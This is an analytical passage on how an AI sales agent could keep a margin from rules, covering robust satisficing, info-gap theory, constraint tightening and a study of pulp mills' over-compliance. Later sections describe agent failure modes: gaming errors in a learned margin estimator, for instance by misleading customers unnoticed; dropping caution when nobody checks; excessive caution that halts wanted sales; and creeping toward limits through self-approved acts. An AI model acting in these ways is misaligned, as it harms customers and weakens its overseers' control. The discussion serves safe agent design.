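Weighting acts by their margin makes borderline ones unlikely. A more direct rule is to choose the satisfactory act with the greatest margin. With a target of 12, the sales agent then chooses (6, 6). Any act that makes 12 sales has at least one setting of 6 or more, so no satisfactory act has a margin above 4, and only (6, 6) has a margin of exactly 4.

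An agent that raises pressure and discount together from 0 also stops at (6, 6), and its margin at a target of *t* is 10 − *t*/2. By the same reasoning, no selection rule can do better at any target, so the best available margin falls to 1 at 18 sales and 0 at 20. The choice of rule matters a great deal at 12 sales, where satisfactory acts have margins from 0 to 4, but hardly matters at 19, where the largest possible margin is ½.

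Suppose the company instead tells the agent to keep a margin of at least *m* and otherwise sell as much as it can. The agent chooses (10 − *m*, 10 − *m*) and makes 20 − 2*m* sales. If *m* is 4, it chooses (6, 6) again and makes 12 sales. Maximizing the margin for a given sales target therefore involves the same trade-off as maximizing sales for a given margin, and an agent told to be as cautious as possible may still have little margin if its target is ambitious.

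The two instructions lead to different acts when circumstances change. Suppose the market weakens, so each unit of pressure or discount brings in only 0.8 of a sale. The agent with a fixed target of 12 now needs 15 units, so it moves to (7.5, 7.5) and its margin falls to 2.5. The agent with a fixed margin of 4 stays at (6, 6) and sells 9.6. A company that cares more about its rules than its sales figures should fix the margin.

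### Robust satisficing

*Robust satisficing* sounds much like this rule. The agent accepts any outcome that is good enough, then uses its remaining freedom of choice to protect that outcome from errors in its beliefs. The best-known version is *info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions in which nobody can put reliable probabilities on what might go wrong.

Ben-Haim (2016), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, writes *G*(*r*, *q*) for the loss from decision *r* when some uncertain quantity has the value *q*. The set *Q*(*h*) contains every value that *q* might have if the agent's estimate is off by up to *h*, so it grows as *h* does. If *G*꜀ is the largest loss the agent can accept, the robustness of a decision is

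*ĥ*(*r*, *G*꜀) = the largest *h* for which *G*(*r*, *q*) ≤ *G*꜀ for every *q* in *Q*(*h*).

A decision's robustness is the largest error that still leaves its worst case acceptable. The agent chooses the most robust decision.

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, applies this to an animal deciding whether to keep feeding where it is or move to another patch. Let *E* be the energy it needs, *A* the energy it expects from staying, *B* the energy it expects from the other patch, and *C* the cost of getting there. If both estimates could be too high by the same fraction, then

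robustness of staying = 1 − *E*/*A*,
robustness of moving = 1 − (*E* + *C*)/*B*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 130 and *C* is 20. An animal that wants as much energy as possible will move, because it expects 110 units instead of 100. But if it needs only 50, staying is safer, because its current patch can fall 50% short of the estimate before the animal goes hungry, and the other patch only 46%. If it needs 90, moving is safer, because the current patch can then fall only 10% short and the other patch 15%.

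Ben-Haim also shows that robustness never increases when the agent demands more, and that an agent demanding exactly what its best estimate predicts usually has none. The second result applies to (6, 6), where the sales agent expects exactly 12 sales and needs 12. Suppose each unit of pressure or discount might sell less than expected by a fraction *h*. An act whose settings add up to *S* then has a robustness of 1 − 12/*S*, which is 0 at (6, 6), 0.25 at (8, 8) and 0.4 at (10, 10). The robust satisficer is protecting itself from missing the target, so it chooses (10, 10), which has a margin of 0.

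Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) gave robust satisficing a form that uses probabilities. In the version that Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, set out, the agent has a best guess *P*₀ at the probability distribution of its circumstances *c*. It looks for the act *x* with the smallest *k* ≥ 0 such that, for every distribution *P*,

average of *f*(*x*, *c*) under *P* ≥ *τ* − *k* × (distance from *P*₀ to *P*).

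Here *f* is the reward and *τ* is the target. Saday and colleagues call *k* the act's *fragility*, and it limits how quickly the average reward can fall below the target as the true distribution moves away from the guess. In their example, a diabetic patient estimates the carbohydrates in a meal and then chooses an insulin dose. The patient may struggle to say how wrong the estimate could be, but can name a safe blood sugar range.

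Suppose the sales agent's settings add up to *S*, and they sell *S* on a normal day and half as much on a bad day. The agent guesses there are no bad days, and the distance between two distributions is the difference in their chance of a bad day. The fragility is then 12 − *S*/2 when *S* is at least 12. It is 6 at (6, 6) and only 2 at (10, 10), so this agent also chooses the limit, (10, 10).

*Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021), which deals with costs instead of rewards, shows why. Its model allows for error in the target but treats the set of permitted acts as a fixed condition, so an act at the edge of that set is as acceptable as one in the middle. Robust satisficing protects an agent from breaking a rule only if somebody makes keeping the rule one of the requirements.

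### Protecting the target and the limits together

Info-gap theory can handle several requirements at once. The lecture notes *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) give each requirement its own threshold and suggest setting the overall robustness equal to that of the least robust requirement. The sales agent could then have three requirements: at least 12 sales, pressure of at most 10, and a discount of at most 10.

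Suppose the agent's settings might end up anywhere within a distance *h* of the point it aims for. The most robust act is then the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the satisfactory triangle. The triangle's sides are 8, 8 and about 11.31, so the circle's radius is (8 + 8 − 11.31)/2, or about 2.34, and its centre is about (7.66, 7.66). The agent expects 15.3 sales there, but its margin is 2.34 instead of 4.

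*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a similar idea, which is to find the solution that can change the most and still be good enough, such as a cake recipe that still works when the baker doesn't follow it exactly. The margin here is the distance to the point where the cake stops being good enough, so it protects the target rather than any rule.

The two kinds of protection conflict sharply. Suppose errors in pressure and discount are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

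| Aim | Chance of breaking a rule | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 0.006% | 50% |
| (6.91, 6.91) | 0.2% | 10% |
| (7.66, 7.66) | 1.9% | 1% |
| (10, 10) | 75% | almost 0% |

An agent that aims for (7.66, 7.66) treats missing the target by a little as no better than breaking a rule by a little. That seems wrong if the rules are real prohibitions. The company could instead decide how often it will accept a missed target and let the agent maximize its margin within that limit. If the company accepts a miss one time in ten, the agent aims for (6.91, 6.91) and breaks a rule about once in 500 attempts.

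It also matters whether a requirement applies on average or every time. Long, Sim and Zhou's formula concerns averages, so an agent using it for the pressure limit could stay within the limit on average and still exceed it on half of the days. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a version of robust satisficing that controls actual misses, which is closer to what a prohibition requires.

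Ben-Haim points out that greater robustness doesn't always mean a better chance of success. He proves that the two go together under certain conditions, including that the outcome moves in only one direction as a single uncertain quantity increases. The sales agent has two limits, which may not be equally uncertain. If the company is sure of its discount limit but suspects that the true pressure limit is 5, the agent would be safer at (5, 7), with a margin of 3, than at (6, 6), with a margin of 4.

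### How engineers set the distance

To give a plant its back-off from the limits, engineers usually use a method called *constraint tightening*. If a rule says that some quantity *g* must not exceed 0, the designer gives the controller the stricter rule

*g* + *b* ≤ 0,

where *b* is the back-off. For the pressure limit, *g* is *p* − 10, so a back-off of 2 means that the controller may not aim above 8. It can then optimize as usual. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) explains that a large back-off sacrifices performance and a small one may not prevent violations, so the designer should use the smallest value that works.

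Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance that the sales agent breaks a rule. It can divide this risk among the rules, as *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) does for industrial processes, so that each of the agent's two limits gets 0.5%. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, each limit needs a back-off of 2.58, so the tightened limits are 7.42 and the agent can plan for at most 14.8 sales. With fifty limits, each would get 0.02% and need a back-off of 3.54. The back-off grows slowly as the number of rules increases, whereas random choice became almost certain to produce a borderline act.

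This calculation is simple because the errors are the same everywhere. According to *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019), the idea began with linear systems, where engineers could calculate a constant back-off in advance. In more complicated systems, the right back-off depends on the current state and is too hard to compute exactly. A salesperson might need to stay further from the pressure limit with a new customer than with a familiar one, whose reactions are easier to predict.

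*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) adds a formal validation step that helps designers choose the back-off and gives probabilistic bounds on how well the plant will keep to its true limits. The method doesn't tighten the limits on control inputs, because those limits usually describe what the machinery can physically do. A fully open valve can't open further, so it needs no margin. Back-offs can also leave the intended operating point outside the tightened limits, and the plant then settles somewhere else.

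*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes a simulated spacecraft that learns to catch a tumbling object and stop it spinning. The designers set limits on thruster force, reaction torque and joint torque below what the hardware can take. Over 1,000 trials, the learned policy exceeded each of these tightened limits in at most 0.12% of control steps. A small excess would use up only part of the margin, so the policy presumably exceeded the hardware limits even less often.

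The same policy exceeded its limits on the target's linear and angular velocity more often, in 2.25% and 3.55% of steps respectively. This was by design, because those limits take effect on contact, when the object is still moving. Violation counts can therefore mislead unless we know which violations the designers expected.

### Paper mills that pollute less than they may

Companies sometimes keep large margins without being told to. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied 251 large American pulp and paper mills in 28 states, whose permits limited how much of certain pollutants they could discharge into water. The records covered 1990 to 2004, except 1997.

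The two pollutant measures were biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the amount of oxygen that organic waste uses as it breaks down, and total suspended solids (TSS). On average, BOD discharges were only 38% of the permitted amount and TSS discharges 31%. Even at the 90th percentile, discharges were 75% of the limit for BOD and 62% for TSS. In a typical month, about 1% of mills were in violation.

Cleaning wastewater costs money, but mills have a reason to discharge less than their permits allow, because they can't control their discharges exactly. Their treatment systems rely on microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, much of the equipment is outdoors, and people make mistakes. Even a large margin didn't remove the risk, since about half of all BOD violations came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the permitted amount.

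Shimshack and Ward examined what happened after a state fined a mill. The whole sample contained only 39 fines, with a median of $9,000, yet in the year after a fine, the other mills in that state reduced their discharges by about 7%. Discharges fell across the whole range, including the lowest quarter, and not only at mills close to their limits, although the drop was larger near the top.

Their explanation is that a fine elsewhere makes a mill think the regulator is more likely to punish its own violations. If *P* is the chance that a violation leads to a fine and *F*(*z*) is the expected penalty when the mill aims for discharge *z*, allowing for random variation, then aiming slightly higher adds

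*P* × *F*′(*z*)

to the mill's expected costs for each extra unit of discharge. A higher *P* gives the mill a reason to aim lower, even if it is already well within its permit.

The BOD results fit this explanation well. Mills at greater risk of BOD fines from random variation responded more strongly when the threat of fines rose. The TSS response didn't track the risk of TSS fines, but it did track the risk of BOD fines. That makes sense because the same treatment removes both pollutants, so a mill that cuts BOD also cuts TSS.

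This explains why the margins changed, but not why they were so large to begin with. Shimshack and Ward say they do not try to explain the persistently low average. Other researchers have suggested pressure from customers and communities, among other causes. The mills also reported their own discharges, but misreporting could lead to prison, and a comparison of reports made with and without inspections showed no sign of falsification.

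The same mechanism would give a sales maximizer a reason to stay inside its limits. Suppose the agent never aims above the limit of 10, but its actual pressure varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1, and each violation is fined the equivalent of 100 sales. Its best target is about 7.3, which leaves a margin of 2.7. If the company catches only one violation in ten, the expected fine per violation is 10 sales and the margin falls to 1.7. If the expected fine is below about 2.5 sales, the agent aims at the limit itself. The agent keeps a margin only because it risks punishment, so it has no reason to keep one if it can control its settings perfectly or if nobody checks.

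### Which distance, and from what?

An agent that maximizes its margin keeps one even when nobody is checking, but it has to know where the prohibitions are. It can choose (6, 6) and still make all its calls at three in the morning if no rule forbids it. Keeping a margin from the known limits does little to prevent this. When a rule is missing, staying close to what experienced salespeople do may work better, since they don't phone customers at night.

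The agent also looks only at the nearest prohibition. Moshe Sniedovich makes a related complaint about info-gap theory in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009). In his example, one option meets the requirement in most of the possibilities and another fails in most of them, but the theory ranks the second as more robust because it does better near the best estimate.

Similarly, one act might be 3 away from breaking a rule, with any larger error, in any direction, breaking one. Another might be 2 away from a rule that covers only a few odd cases, with any error that misses those cases being safe, however large. An agent that chooses the greatest margin picks the first act. This is right if errors are nearly always below 3, but probably wrong if they are often around 10. Judging acts by their nearest limit makes sense only when the agent's errors are small compared with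 the distances involved.

A single unavoidable limit can also make the agent disregard how close it is to other limits. Suppose a new rule about delivery times leaves the sales agent a margin of ½ whatever it does. Its overall margin can't exceed ½, so (9.5, 2.5) now ties with (6, 6), and the agent no longer has a reason to stay away from the pressure limit. A simple fix is to compare the next smallest margins when the smallest are equal, and so on.

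Choosing a unit of distance is harder. Suppose the company decides that a unit of discount matters twice as much as a unit of pressure. The agent should then make 10 − *p* equal to 2 × (10 − *d*), so it chooses about (4.67, 7.33) instead of (6, 6), even though sales and the limits haven't changed. Expressing each distance as a percentage of its limit wouldn't solve this, because a company can write the same rule in more than one way. A rule to give discounts of at most 10% is also a rule to charge at least 90% of the full price. A 9% discount is 10% below the first limit but only about 1% above the second.

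The most defensible unit is the size of a typical error. *Robustness and Opportuneness* does this for investments, using past variation in returns to set the shape of the region of possible errors. If the sales agent's pressure varies twice as much as its discount, it should stay twice as far from the pressure limit as from the discount limit, which again gives (4.67, 7.33). But this needs a record of errors, and some rules don't have a natural scale. It isn't obvious, for example, how far an evasive answer is from a lie, or whether it is further than a pushy phone call is from harassment.

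### When the agent estimates its own margin

If nobody can write a formula for the distance, designers might train a model to estimate it. The agent would then look for the act with the greatest *estimated* margin, which would also tend to turn up the acts whose margin the model overestimates most.

Ramachandra and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the *optimizer's curse*, in investing. An investor who chooses the portfolio that looks best on past data will usually be disappointed, partly because it looks best through luck. Suppose the sales agent compares 100 borderline acts, each with a true margin of ½, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The act it chooses will have an estimated margin of about 3 on average. If it compares 10,000 such acts, the estimate rises to about 4.4, but the true margin is still ½.

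Systematic errors may be worse. If the model learned from customer complaints, for example, it might give a high margin to any tactic that misleads customers without their noticing. An agent searching for the greatest margin would then have a reason to use such tactics. This resembles edge instantiation, with the agent pushing caution to an extreme.

A designer could subtract an allowance for error from each estimate, with a larger allowance where the model was trained on fewer examples. That would help when the model is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong. Limiting the search would also help, because the overestimate grows with the number of acts the agent considers.

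### Too much caution

The act with the greatest margin in the permitted square is (0, 0), which sells nothing. Only the target keeps the agent from choosing it. If the company says no sales are needed this week, the agent will stop work, even if customers are asking to buy. This may be what the company wants after a scandal, but usually it means the target left something out. Raising the target by one sale then reduces the agent's margin by half a unit.

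Some targets leave out things that matter much more than sales. On Mary's bridge, suppose that saving eight passengers is good enough and that the heavy sandbag is very slightly more likely to slip and injure Bob. The lighter sandbag then has the greater margin, so an agent following this rule throws it, and two passengers die so that the risk to Bob can be very slightly lower. The rule gives no weight to benefits above the target, even when securing them would reduce the margin only a little.

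An agent can avoid this by requiring enough margin instead of the greatest. *Robustness and Opportuneness* calls a required level of robustness *demanded robustness*. In its example, a town monitors a river for contamination at a limited number of points, using an estimate of how steeply contamination can rise and fall between them. A demanded robustness of 0.5 means that the town must still detect dangerous contamination if the true figure is 50% higher than estimated. The town chooses how many monitoring points to use and when to sound the alarm to meet this standard.

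If the sales agent must keep a margin of at least 2, it can choose any satisfactory act with pressure and discount both at 8 or below. These acts fill a quarter of the original triangle. An agent that wants the most sales takes (8, 8), and one that wants the cheapest act takes (8, 4) if pressure costs less than discount. Without the requirement, both agents would have chosen acts with a margin of 0. Likewise, Mary can throw the heavy sandbag as long as the risk to Bob is small enough.

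Requiring a minimum margin also shows when a target is too high. With a target of 18, no act that meets the target has a margin of 2, so the agent should report that it can't meet both requirements. An agent that maximized its margin would choose (9, 9) without reporting a problem. The company still has to decide how much margin is enough, and for that it needs some idea of how large the errors might be.

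The requirement doesn't fully solve the problem of learned estimates. It removes the agent's reason to look for the highest estimate, but the agent can still exploit errors around the threshold. If it looks for the act that uses the fewest resources among those with an estimated margin of at least 2, it has a reason to find acts whose true margin is smaller, since those often use fewer resources.

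Designers could therefore also restrict the agent to acts similar to ones people have already reviewed and accepted. Suppose the company has accepted (5, 6), (6, 6) and (7, 6). If the agent may choose any satisfactory act within 1 unit of one of these, it will never set pressure above 8 or discount above 7, even if it doesn't know the limits. Accepted examples can also reflect rules that nobody wrote down. For instance, a reviewer would probably object to a call at three in the morning.

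This approach still needs a measure of similarity, so the problem with units remains. It also helps little with a new kind of task, because there are no examples nearby. The agent mustn't add its own acts to the list just because nobody complained. If it did, it could start from (7, 6), raise pressure by 1 each time, and reach the limit in three steps, each very similar to something it had already done.
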